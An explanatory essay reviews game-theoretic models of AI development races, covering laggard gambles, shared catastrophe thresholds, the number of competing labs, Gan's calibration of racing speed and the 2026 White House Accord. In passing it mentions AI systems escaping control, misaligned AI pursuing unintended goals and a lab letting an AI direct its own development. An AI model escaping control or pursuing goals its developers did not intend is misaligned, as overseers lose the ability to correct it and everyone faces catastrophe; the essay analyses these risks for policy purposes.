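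Konrad calls these two sides of one effect. The prospect of an easy win later makes contestants fight harder for an early lead. So even if a clear lead did make AI development calmer, labs might race recklessly to get one.

The trailing side has more reason to continue if each round is worth something in itself, as a new AI model is when customers pay for it. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower with almost as good a chance as the leader may still drop out if it can never move ahead, but it competes hard if it can overtake in one jump. Drugov and Ryvkin also mention models in which a trailing player makes a last stand because losing carries a penalty.

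### Golfers against Tiger Woods

The best-known field evidence comes from golf. Brown (2011), in *Quitters Never Win*, compared professional golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods, the dominant player of the period. When Woods played, the others scored on average about 0.2 strokes worse in the first round and about 0.8 strokes worse over the whole tournament. The effect varied with how well Woods was playing. Brown found no sign that the others did worse because they took more risks.

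Woods chose which tournaments to enter, so a simple comparison could confuse the effect of his presence with that of a difficult course. Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017) redid the analysis in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, comparing each golfer's results with his usual results on the same course and adjusting for weather, prize money and the strength of the field. Brown had estimated an effect of 0.6 strokes in the first round and 1.4 over the tournament for the 20 or so highest-ranked players, who had the most to lose from Woods's presence.

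Connolly and Rendleman's *The (Adverse) Incentive Effects of Competing with Superstars* (2014) argued that the design was flawed and that the effect disappeared once they corrected it. One problem was that players in the same tournament face the same conditions, such as hole positions, so their scores are not independent. Babington and colleagues allowed for this and added tournaments that Brown had left out. Their first-round estimate for the top players was 0.68 strokes, with a standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of 0.35. Their estimate for the whole tournament was 1.09 strokes, with a standard error of 1.03, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

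They also looked for the effect among the rivals of Annika Sörenstam in women's golf and of Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn in skiing, and found no robust effect on highly ranked rivals. The skiing results also help test whether weaker contestants take more risks, because a skier can gamble on a faster but more dangerous line. If weaker skiers had gambled more against Maier, more of them should have failed to finish. In the men's downhill, the share of lower-ranked skiers who failed to finish fell by about 5 percentage points when Maier raced, and the share of unranked skiers fell by about 8.

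Experimental results are mixed too. Chowdhury and colleagues describe one experiment in which unequal budgets reduced total effort but unequal prize values made no clear difference. In another, unequal abilities raised total effort. This evidence is too weak to support a forecast that AI labs will slow down once one pulls ahead. There is also an important difference between athletes and labs, since a lab that gives up may save billions of dollars, while a golfer who trains less saves only some effort.

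### The case for a large lead

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lead can make the race safer even if no team gives up. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so the leader is sure to win with any safety level below the size of its lead. A team with a capability of 0.9 can keep its safety just under 0.6 and still beat a rival with a capability of 0.3 that has abandoned safety altogether. If the rival's capability is 0.8, the leader can guarantee victory only with a safety level below 0.1.

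This assumes that the leader will use its lead to improve safety, and that the rival's recklessness does no harm because the rival loses. The second assumption fails if a state or lab that is behind can deploy a dangerous system before the leader has finished.

### The laggard's gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a risky technology over time, moving by chance through three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. A state that reaches the third level can win without any risk.

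A win is worth 0, a loss costs e, and a disaster costs each side 1. Here e is the enmity between the states, and it is below 1, so both prefer defeat to disaster. In one example, a state that deploys at the limit of its knowledge causes a disaster 11 percent of the time, and one that deploys a level below its limit does so 1 percent of the time. Suppose an attempt with level-1 technology ends the race, in victory or disaster, 14 percent of the time.

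If both states are at level 2, each can deploy level-1 technology at the lower risk. An attempt has a 14 percent chance of ending a race that the state would otherwise lose half the time. This reduces the state's expected loss by 0.14 × e/2, while the attempt itself adds a loss of 0.01, so it is worthwhile if e is above about 0.14.

A state still at level 1 has only the 11 percent option. If it waits while the leader deploys, it will almost certainly lose, so an attempt saves roughly 0.14 × e and costs 0.11. The gamble becomes worthwhile when e is above about 0.8. With the remaining numbers from their example, the chance that the race ends in disaster is:

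| Enmity | What the laggard does | Risk with one state ahead | Risk with both at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| **0.5** | Waits | 7% | 7% |
| **0.9** | Gambles | 41% | 7% |

At an enmity of 0.5, the lead reduces the risk, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because the leader keeps deploying the safer version. At an enmity of 0.9, a laggard becomes much less dangerous if it catches up, because it can then build an equally powerful system that it understands better.

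Stafford and colleagues prove a general version for cases where the safer option carries little risk, the riskier one carries moderate risk, and knowledge advances either slowly or quickly enough. The result depends on enmity multiplied by the effectiveness of the laggard's technology. If this product is very low, nobody deploys early. In a middle range, a tie is riskier than a gap, and above that range a gap is riskier. A gap is therefore safe when the laggard is far behind and its technology has little chance of working, but unsafe when the laggard is hostile and nearly competitive.

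A laggard may also stay out of the race because the technology is too dangerous. In another of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, the laggard stops deploying once the risk at the limit of its knowledge exceeds about 17 percent, and above about 20 percent the leader waits too. Safety research that lowered the risk from just over 20 percent to 16 percent could make a disaster more likely overall by bringing both states back into the race.

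The model leaves out spending, and knowledge grows at the same rate however hard a state tries. If states could choose how much to spend, a discouraged laggard might learn more slowly and never reach the dangerous middle ground, or a desperate one might spend heavily to catch up.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* takes a more favorable view of large gaps. Each of its two countries chooses either to race toward superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause, which means putting safety first and moving more slowly. A country that pauses can still win. The key quantity is C, the loss from a catastrophe, measured against a safe win worth 1.

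The model uses the difference form of the contest formula, and racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a country's odds by about 4.5 in the baseline. With the prize going entirely to the winner, the paper's threshold formulas give these stable outcomes, with the risk of catastrophe in parentheses:

| Leader's chance if both act alike | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50% (no gap)** | Both race (15%) | Both pause (0%) or both race (15%) | Both pause (0%) or both race (15%) |
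| **88%** | Both race (15%) | Leader pauses, laggard races (6%) | Both pause (0%) |
| **95%** | Leader pauses, laggard races (3%) | Leader pauses, laggard races (3%) | Both pause (0%) |

The paper calls the outcome in which only the laggard races "Subversion." The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely, while the laggard races because it has little chance otherwise. At C = 1, a large enough lead cuts the risk from 15 to 3 percent. At C = 3, the lead helps if evenly matched countries would have distrusted each other and raced. If they could have agreed to pause, the lead prevents that agreement, because the laggard now prefers to race whatever the leader does.

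If the winner's advantage is smaller, so that a country that loses safely gets 0.3 instead of nothing, the laggard also pauses at C = 3 for both gaps in the table.

The two models disagree mainly about how dangerous a desperate laggard is. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a racing country that wins causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, whether it started ahead or behind, and a larger gap makes the laggard less likely to win. In Stafford and colleagues' example, the laggard's attempt is 11 times as risky as the same attempt by a better-informed state, and it can cause a disaster without winning. Stafford and colleagues' assumption seems closer to the truth if safety depends on experience with advanced systems, and the other model's does if a follower can copy the leader's safety methods along with its technology.

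### Widening or narrowing the gap

American restrictions on chip exports to China, which Stafford and colleagues discuss, work roughly like a handicap on the laggard. In a Tullock contest, such a handicap lowers both sides' spending. In the race between states, however, it reduces the danger only if it leaves the laggard too weak to gamble. A restriction that holds a hostile rival one step behind, with systems that still work fairly well, may keep it in the most dangerous position. Chinese developers that trail by months look more like this capable laggard than a hopeless one, although a lag in commercial models is weak evidence of how either government would deploy a risky system.

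Stafford and colleagues note that other countries could make such a moment safer by helping the laggard catch up or helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard stops trying. They advise against treating either as a general rule. With three states, the safest arrangement can be two leaders and one laggard. They suggest reducing enmity instead, through institutions that build trust, because in their model lower enmity never increases the minimum risk of disaster, whoever is ahead.

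## Cutting corners when a catastrophe would strike every contestant

In 1942, physicists on the American atomic bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, first thought it better to lose the war than to run that risk, but later decided he could accept a risk of up to about three in a million. Such a fire would have destroyed both Germany and the United States, whichever country tested a bomb first.

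Polborn uses this episode to introduce a model in which the conduct that helps a player win also endangers all the others. The model also fits criminal gangs whose violence could provoke a crackdown on every gang in the city. Polborn assumes that a technology becomes catastrophic beyond some threshold, which is the same for everyone and which nobody knows in advance. Fudenberg and Koh make the same assumption.

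### The loosest restraints set the risk

Each of n players chooses how loosely to restrain its technology, x, which is also its strength in a Tullock contest with decisiveness r. Loosening the restraints carries no direct penalty, and the chance of a catastrophe, F(x), depends only on the loosest player's x. Winning is worth π, surviving without winning is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −1, so at π = 0.1 a player values winning a tenth as much as it fears the catastrophe. A player that wins with probability p when there is no catastrophe has an expected payoff of (1 − F)pπ − F.

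1. A player whose restraints are tighter than somebody else's can loosen them without adding to the risk, because the loosest player has already set it. Doing so improves its chance of winning at no cost. In any equilibrium where players don't randomize, they therefore all choose the same x.
2. From that common level, nobody wants to tighten. The others would keep the risk where it was, and the careful player would only become less likely to win.
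3. A player might still want to go further than the rest. Loosening by 1 percent raises its chance of winning by about r(n − 1)/n² percentage points. It also lowers everyone's chance of survival by ε percent, where ε is what Polborn calls the survival elasticity. A catastrophe would cost the player 1, plus the π/n it could otherwise expect to win.
4. The player stays put if the loss is at least as large as the gain, or r(n − 1)π/n² ≤ ε(1 + π/n). Rearranging gives

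r(n − 1)π / [n(n + π)] ≤ ε.

The left side measures the incentive to cut corners. In Polborn's numerical example, the risk rises in proportion to x, so ε equals the odds of a catastrophe, F/(1 − F). With two players, r = 1 and π = 0.1, the incentive is 0.024, so the safest equilibrium has a 2.3 percent chance of catastrophe.

If the players value winning differently, the highest π determines the common level of restraint. Any player who loosens its restraints beyond that level adds the same risk and improves its odds of winning by the same amount, so the player who most wants to win is the first to find this worthwhile. The rest then follow, by the reasoning in step 1. If one of two players has a π of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the risk rises from 2.3 to 9.1 percent, and the player whose π is still 0.1 loosens its restraints as far as the other does. That player's expected payoff falls from 0.026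 to −0.045, but tightening its own restraints would lower it further.

There is also always a much worse equilibrium. If everyone else has dropped all restraint, the risk is already at its maximum and a lone careful player gains nothing. Polborn cites Hirshleifer's argument that players in such games would naturally settle on the best equilibrium, and adds that they would do so if they moved one after another. This is less reassuring for AI labs, which can't easily observe one another's internal safeguards.

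### When a small advantage decides the race

The incentive to cut corners is proportional to r, so a decisive contest can make it strong even when the prize is small. If two players again have π = 0.1, and dropping all restraint carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, the safest equilibrium has a risk of 6.7 percent at r = 3 and 19 percent at r = 10. From r = 28 upward, the only equilibrium of this kind has no restraint. Each player's expected payoff is then −0.37, whereas each would get 0.05 if both stayed completely safe.

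At a decisiveness of 28, which is extreme, a technology 10 percent stronger than its rival wins 14 times in 15. But however small the prize, the players give up all restraint if r is high enough. If the prize were only a hundredth the size of the loss from a catastrophe, they would do so once r reached about 268.

A player in an ordinary Tullock contest could avoid a loss like this by staying out, but a player who stays out of the AGI race would still be harmed if the catastrophe happened.

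### Are two rivals the worst case?

Polborn concludes that the danger arises once a developer has a rival, but that further rivals make developers more careful. A single developer has nobody to beat and stays safe. The danger is greatest with two developers, provided that π is below 1.

An extra rival affects the incentive to cut corners in two ways. With more players, relaxing safety slightly is less likely to change who wins, which favors restraint. But each player also expects a smaller share of the prize, so it has less to lose from a catastrophe, which favors recklessness. The second effect is weak when π is small, because nearly all of the loss then comes from the catastrophe itself, which harms each player just as much when there are more of them.

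The incentive falls between two players and three only if π is below 1. Between three and four it falls if π is below 5, and between four and five if π is below 11. With r = 1 and a risk proportional to looseness, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is:

| Players | π = 0.1 | π = 1 | π = 3 | π = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 2.3% | 14.3% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| **3** | 2.1% | 14.3% | 25.0% | 33.9% |
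| **4** | 1.8% | 13.0% | 24.3% | 34.9% |
| **5** | 1.5% | 11.8% | 23.1% | 34.8% |
| **10** | 0.9% | 7.6% | 17.2% | 31.0% |

Polborn considers a π below 1 a mild assumption. Someone with a π of 1 would be indifferent between safely losing the race and a coin toss between victory and catastrophe, and almost everyone would refuse that coin toss if the catastrophe were human extinction.

But a company that counted only its own money might accept it. Its shareholders would lose whatever the company would have been worth after losing the race, which could be much less than the prize. Gan's baseline scenario, which includes only the labs' commercial stakes, corresponds to a π of 3. Whether a third lab makes this race more reckless therefore depends partly on whether executives consider the risk to their own lives or only to their company's share price.

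### Small steps and leaps

Another weakness of Polborn's formula is that it only rules out small steps beyond the common level. In the example with r = 30 and π = 0.1, it gives a risk of 42 percent for two players and 21 percent for ten. But at 21 percent, one of the ten could loosen its restraints by 10 percent in a single move, which would raise its chance of winning from 10 to 66 percent and the risk by two percentage points. The lowest risk at which no player would gain from such a large step is 34 percent. Ten players are still safer than two here, but by much less than the formula implies.

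Leaps can even reverse the result. Suppose each lab must either keep its restraints, at no risk, or drop them all, at a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and almost certainly beat any rival that hasn't done the same. With π = 0.5, dropping them against careful rivals gives an expected payoff of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2. Careful labs get 0.25 each if there are two of them and about 0.17 each if there are three, so a lab gains by dropping its restraints when it has two careful rivals but not when it has one.

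A third competitor makes it harder to win by getting slightly ahead, but it makes trying to get far ahead more attractive, because a lab with more rivals has a smaller chance of winning by the ordinary route and so gives up less by trying. Polborn's result is plausible when labs are choosing between slightly shorter and slightly longer testing, but much less plausible when they are choosing whether to let an AI system take over its own further development.

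### One shared threshold or many separate risks

The assumption about where the risk comes from matters even more. In Polborn's model, a second lab that is as lax about safety as the first adds no danger, because both are on the same side of the same threshold. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) use two other assumptions, one in which every lab has an independent chance of causing a disaster and one in which only the winner can cause it.

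They don't examine how the number of labs affects the outcome, but it is easy to put their rules into Polborn's model. The table below keeps r = 1 and π = 0.1, and changes only the source of the risk:

| Labs | Loosest lab sets the risk | Every lab adds its own risk | Only the winner's risk counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 2.3% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| **3** | 2.1% | 6.2% | 5.7% |
| **5** | 1.5% | 7.5% | 6.8% |
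| **10** | 0.9% | 8.5% | 7.6% |

In the middle column, each lab is exactly as careful as in the first. With ten labs, each has less than a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, but there are ten such chances, and together they come to 8.5 percent. The labs respond to competition just as Polborn predicts, and the world is less safe anyway. (In one version of Gan's model, too, total risk rises even where each lab races less hard.)

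In the last column, the labs themselves become more reckless. A lab that cuts corners suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and it is less likely to win when more labs compete.

The same logic explains why Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams usually add danger, since in their model only the winner's safety counts. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, where μ is the highest possible capability. That gain doesn't depend on the number of teams. The drawback is the extra risk in cases where the team would have won anyway. With n teams this is ε/n, so it shrinks as teams join. With μ = 1 and the highest enmity, the equilibrium chance of disaster is 1 − 1/n, which is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five.

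Their result also has an exception. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, a larger field is safer. Weak teams skimp on safety and strong ones don't need to, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. At an enmity of 0.5, with capabilities ranging up to 5 and safety still between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent with five teams and 3 percent with two. If capabilities range only up to 1, the chance is 72 percent with five teams and 56 percent with two.

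For AI, a shared threshold suits a danger that comes from the technology itself, such as systems above some level of capability escaping control no matter who trained them. A lab's own mistakes, such as a flaw its tests missed, are better treated as separate risks. AGI probably involves both. Labs train different systems and test them in different ways, so a fifth lab would very likely add a new way for things to go wrong. The middle column is therefore a better guide than the first, even if Polborn is right about how each lab would behave.

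### A fixed pool of resources

A year after that paper, Polborn reached the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals, in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources in this model, they put more of it into speed and less into safety, and the risk of doom from AGI rises. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as others enter.

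Once the number of firms passes a critical level, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

Polborn's payoffs illustrate this. Suppose π is 0.5 and two firms are racing with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe. A third firm has an expected payoff of −0.3 if it stays out. If it joins, raises the risk to 35 percent and wins a third of the time, its expected payoff is 0.65 × 0.5/3 − 0.35, or about −0.24. It therefore joins, although all three firms would be better off if nobody raced. So a chief executive could sincerely warn that AGI is likely to end badly and still spend billions on building it.

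In the ordinary contests of earlier sections, firms stop entering when they no longer expect to profit. That limit does not hold here, because the payoff from staying out also falls as the race becomes more dangerous. Firms may stay in a crowded AI race that none of them thinks is worth winning, because leaving would not protect them from a catastrophe.

Extra rivals can do harm even when resources are not scarce, as the last two columns of the table above show for the case where cutting corners uses no resources. But scarcity changes what a government could do about that harm.

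### Fewer firms, more resources, and promises

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, resource regulation, commitment devices and a cautious public competitor each improve welfare in some circumstances.

The case for consolidation is strongest where every lab adds its own risk. With the numbers used above, merging three labs into two would cut the chance of catastrophe from 6.2 to 4.6 percent. If the least careful lab sets the risk for everyone, the same merger would raise the chance slightly, from 2.1 to 2.3 percent, and only merging all the labs into one would reduce it. Armstrong and colleagues also favor encouraging teams to merge, and think that splitting them up would be useful only in very specific situations.

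In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of doom only when there are fewer firms than the critical number, and raises it when there are more. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

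Jensen and colleagues also find that extra resources can help or harm, but in their model the effect depends on the technology. Labs buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Let θ be the percentage by which the odds of avoiding a disaster fall when performance rises by 1 percent. If performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power put into them, increasing both kinds of computing power in the same proportion improves the odds when θ is below 1 and worsens them when θ is above 1. For example, doubling both would improve a lab's odds by 19 percent at θ = 0.5 and worsen them by 16 percent at θ = 1.5. At θ = 1.5, more expensive computing power would make a race between two identical labs safer.

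In the model, a large enough subsidy to one lab makes a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rival can hardly compete and the favored lab can spend freely on safety. A modest subsidy can make a disaster more likely by provoking the rival to cut corners. This suggests that modest support for a national champion could be worse than none, though the results come from solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, not from a general proof.

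The two models with Polborn as an author also give different results for promises of restraint. In the later one, a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly and investing in safety leads its competitors to slow down too, and they can all end up better off. In the earlier one, a promise achieves little. With two players, π = 0.1 and r = 1, the equilibrium risk is 2.3 percent. Suppose one player commits to restraints tight enough for a risk of 1 percent. The other loosens its restraints to a level that carries a risk of 2.0 percent, so the promise cuts the risk by about an eighth. The player who made it wins a third of the time instead of half, and its expected payoff falls by more than half.

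A rule that binds everyone avoids this problem in both models. In the UChicago Harris account, Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company that lobbies for regulation while racing as hard as it can isn't necessarily hypocritical, because it may want a limit that it would be foolish to adopt alone.

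In the same account, a public AGI project that put safety before speed could help by offering a safer route to the technology and by encouraging private firms to be more careful. If the danger is a shared threshold, most of the benefit would have to come from the second effect, because the most reckless competitor limits how safe the world can be, however careful the public lab is.

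## How much of the racing speed comes from competition for the prize

A lab in a dangerous race has two reasons to go faster than the industry as a whole would choose. First, it bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality. Second, arriving earlier improves its odds of winning the prize at its rivals' expense. Gan uses a model to try to measure how much each reason contributes.

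Each of the three labs reserves 5 percent of its computing power for safety research and chooses once how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. Otherwise, every lab keeps a fixed value B, and one also wins a prize Π. Each lab's chance of winning depends on the gaps between the labs' arrival dates.

Gan defines the takeoff as the 18 months between automated machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists, and assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff is over. At full speed, each lab puts half of its computing power into capability research, and the takeoff carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation.

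### What a month of delay is worth

If all the labs halved their research share to 25 percent, they would finish in 22 months instead of 18. The delay is short partly because the pace of research grows only with the square root of the computing power it uses. Computing power in the model also doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so a slower lab has more of it by the time it reaches each stage.

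Delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, and a year of safety research cuts all later danger by 64 percent. But delay also means more months with dangerous systems running. Gan combines the two effects by adding up the monthly risks into a cumulative hazard H. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 percent chance corresponds to an H of 1.39.

The value of a month, V, is the amount by which H falls when every lab arrives one month later. At full speed V is 0.083, so a month's delay lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. V shrinks as the labs slow down, because they have already gained knowledge that reduces the danger, so another month removes less of it.

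### Where labs stop slowing down

Under a common rule, the industry sets the same research share for every lab to maximize their joint expected payoff. Delay doesn't change any lab's odds of winning, so its only downside is that the labs receive their payoffs later. With a discount rate r of 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year, they keep slowing down until V = r.

A racing lab stops much sooner. Suppose that each of the three labs is worth $100 billion without the prize, and the prize is worth $300 billion. The prize's share of the industry's value, π, is then 300/600, or 0.5, as in Gan's baseline. (Polborn used the same letter for something else.) Each lab expects to be worth $200 billion if there is no catastrophe. If one of them speeds up enough to arrive a month early:

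1. Its chance of winning rises from 33.3 to 35 percent, which is worth $5 billion. This uses the sensitivity to arrival dates given earlier, 7.5 percent a month, or κ = 0.075.
2. It receives its payoff a month sooner, which is worth another $0.5 billion.
3. It causes a third of the industry's danger, so it adds V/3 to the cumulative hazard. At a V of 8.25 percent, this cuts everyone's chance of survival by 2.75 percent of its previous level. The lab's own loss is $5.5 billion, which exactly cancels its gains.

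For N labs, the gain is r + κ(N − 1)π/N as a share of the lab's expected value, and the loss is V/N. Setting them equal and multiplying by N gives the racing condition

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The same month costs the other two labs $16 billion together, $11 billion from the extra danger and $5 billion from their lower odds of winning. The first lab doesn't include either amount in its calculation.

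### Ninety-one percent or thirty-nine

The contest and the hazard externality can each be removed from the model separately. Awarding the prize by lottery removes the contest, and having each lab count all the danger its own research adds removes the externality.

| Forces at work | V where labs stop slowing | Research share | Takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both (racing)** | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
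| **Contest only** | 2.8% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| **Hazard externality only** | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| **Neither (common rule)** | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

A common rule lowers the risk from 75 to 6 percent, or by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers it by 63 points, which is 91 percent of that reduction. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards lowers it by the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the reduction. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

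The order matters because the two forces multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the danger behaves as though every private gain from speed were three times as large. This raises V at the stopping point from 0.25 to 0.75 percent without the prize, and from 2.75 to 8.25 percent with it.

Removing the contest and changing nothing else would close 91 percent of the gap, and removing only the hazard externality would close 61 percent. These figures add up to 152 percent, so the 91 percent is a poor measure of the share of the race caused by competition for the prize.

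### A speed chosen in advance

Gan chose κ to fit an assumed racing speed, not from a measurement. The calibration assumes that racing labs put 50 percent of their computing power into research, where V is 8.3 percent. Discounting and the hazard externality account for 0.75 of this, and κ is set so that the contest supplies the rest. If some of the speed actually comes from investors' impatience, scientific ambition or fear of China, it is still counted as competition for the prize. The model can therefore show that discounting and the hazard externality are too weak to explain such speed at such a high risk, but not that the prize is the explanation.

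The fit also determines only the product of κ and π, so a sharper contest for a smaller prize would explain the same speed equally well. If κ stays at 0.075 but the prize's share of industry value is 25 percent instead of 50, labs put only 8 percent into research and the risk falls to 49 percent.

The AI Futures Project offered the 75 percent risk, the 18 months and the three companies as a scenario "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about them. When Gan refits the model to a 25 percent risk at full speed, the contest's share of the gap drops to 69 percent if the contest is removed first, 20 percent if it is removed last and 44 percent on average.

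If the risk is below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality alone would push labs past the assumed speed, even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than average. But labs act on the risk their executives believe in, and executives who put it at 5 percent would go at least this fast without a prize.

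If the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes 50 percent research an equilibrium. The same total danger is spread over fewer months, so staying at each stage becomes more dangerous and delay is worth less. With κ kept at 0.075, labs facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff race as fast as the model allows. The median forecasts that Gan quotes for this stretch run from 9 to 18 months, so takeoffs this short are plausible.

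Perhaps the shakiest input is how much safety a month of delay adds. The AI Futures Project guessed that a system of outside risk assessments could bring the risk down to around 40 percent. Gan uses that number for a different policy, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff. If safety knowledge didn't grow at all, delay would only prolong the exposure, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs.

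### Slowing down early or late

A lab that devotes only 0.06 percent of its computing power to research can still do substantial research if its total computing power doubles every six months. Over 69 months the total grows about 2,900-fold, so by the end 0.06 percent of it is more than the lab's entire computing power at the start. However, labs that had stopped racing would probably buy fewer chips, and the model doesn't include this response.

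A constant share also puts nearly all of the delay in the early, less dangerous part of the takeoff. Under Gan's formulas, the second half of the rise in capability takes about 3 months at full speed and less than 5 under the common rule. About 49 of the 51 extra months come before the halfway point, although three-quarters of the danger at full speed comes after it.

This does little harm in the model, which assumes that a month of safety research adds the same knowledge whenever it happens. The AI Futures Project disagrees with that assumption and wants most of the extra time late in the takeoff, when more capable AI systems could help with the safety work. If it is right, the 6 percent figure for the common rule is too optimistic, and a rule that tightened as capability rose would do better.

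A government might also refuse to wait that long. If the common rule could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7 percent, and the risk would still be 47 percent. That figure is probably more useful than the 6 percent for judging real proposals. Both benchmarks maximize the labs' own payoffs and leave out their customers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm, so neither is a social optimum.

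### From two labs to five

Gan finds that more labs race harder, as long as the prize and each lab's own value stay the same:

| Labs | V where labs stop slowing | Research share | Takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 5.0% | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| **3** | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| **4** | 10.6% | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| **5** | 12.5% | 95% | 15 | 81% |

When another lab joins the race, each lab takes a smaller share of the danger into account and has one more competitor to take the prize from. Each new lab brings its own computing power, unlike in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, where the pool is fixed.

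With four labs in the model, all resources go to safety and research, and none go to serving customers. No real company would do that. The modeled labs do because their payoffs leave out revenue from customers, so the only downside of racing is danger. Including that revenue would slow the race, probably most where the table shows labs giving up their customers entirely.

The table also assumes that at a given research share, four labs create no more total danger than two. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, V at the stopping point peaks with three labs and falls to 8.0 percent with four and 7.5 percent with five. Each lab then races a little less hard as the number of labs grows beyond three, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

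### Publishing every finding

If every lab had to publish its capability findings immediately, they would all work from the same frontier. No lab could get ahead, and the contest would disappear.

The hazard externality would disappear too. With three labs, extra research by one lab would bring the common arrival date forward a third as much, and add a third as much danger, as the same increase by all three. Each lab would therefore weigh danger against earlier arrival in the same proportion as the industry does under a common rule. It would stop at V = r, and the risk would fall to 6 percent without any limit on research.

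Labs would have a strong incentive to cheat by holding back their findings. A month's head start from unpublished work would be worth $5 billion in the earlier example, and a three-month delay in publishing would raise a lab's chance of winning from 33 to nearly 39 percent. Gan also points out that foreign rivals could read the findings. The model covers only the danger of misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. It leaves out the possibility that published findings would help terrorists or criminals, which is one of the main objections to openness.

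A narrower use of the same idea looks more practical. The AI Futures Project proposes that labs spend a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps eventually 25 percent, on safety research and publish nearly all of the code and results. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. But a lab would have little reason to use this computing power to improve its models, because it would bear the full expense and share the benefit with its competitors.

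### One careful lab

If one of the three labs adopts the common rule's research share on its own, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

In the example with a $300 billion prize, the careful lab's chance of winning falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent. Its expected value, after allowing for the risk of catastrophe and the delay, drops from about $48 billion to $38 billion, while each rival's rises from $48 billion to about $102 billion. Under a common rule, each of the three labs would get nearly $160 billion.

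The rivals slow down because each now expects to win half the time, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe. If the careful lab held back less, they might not slow down at all. When all labs race at nearly the same speed, rivals respond to one lab's restraint by slowing down only if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2). With three labs this threshold is 3, which equals the baseline ratio, so the rivals don't respond. If the prize were smaller, they would speed up.

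A promise by all three would not hold either, according to Gan, because each lab would gain by breaking it. This conclusion depends on labs choosing their research shares once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms keep adjusting their speed while safety improves at a steady rate. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, racing and holding back are both equilibria, and when the risk is high enough, holding back is the only one. Continual adjustment is the more realistic assumption if labs can see their rivals speed up, because they can change their research budgets within weeks.

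### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called it "morally binding," as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Each company promised internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The one-page text mentions possible future laws but contains no penalties and no limit on speed.

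The companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3 and agreed to deadlines. They will form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a process for implementing the controls by December 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committees review compliance by then. The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

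In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because a lab still gains just as much from arriving a month earlier. Even if the four promises became law, each lab could still choose its own speed.

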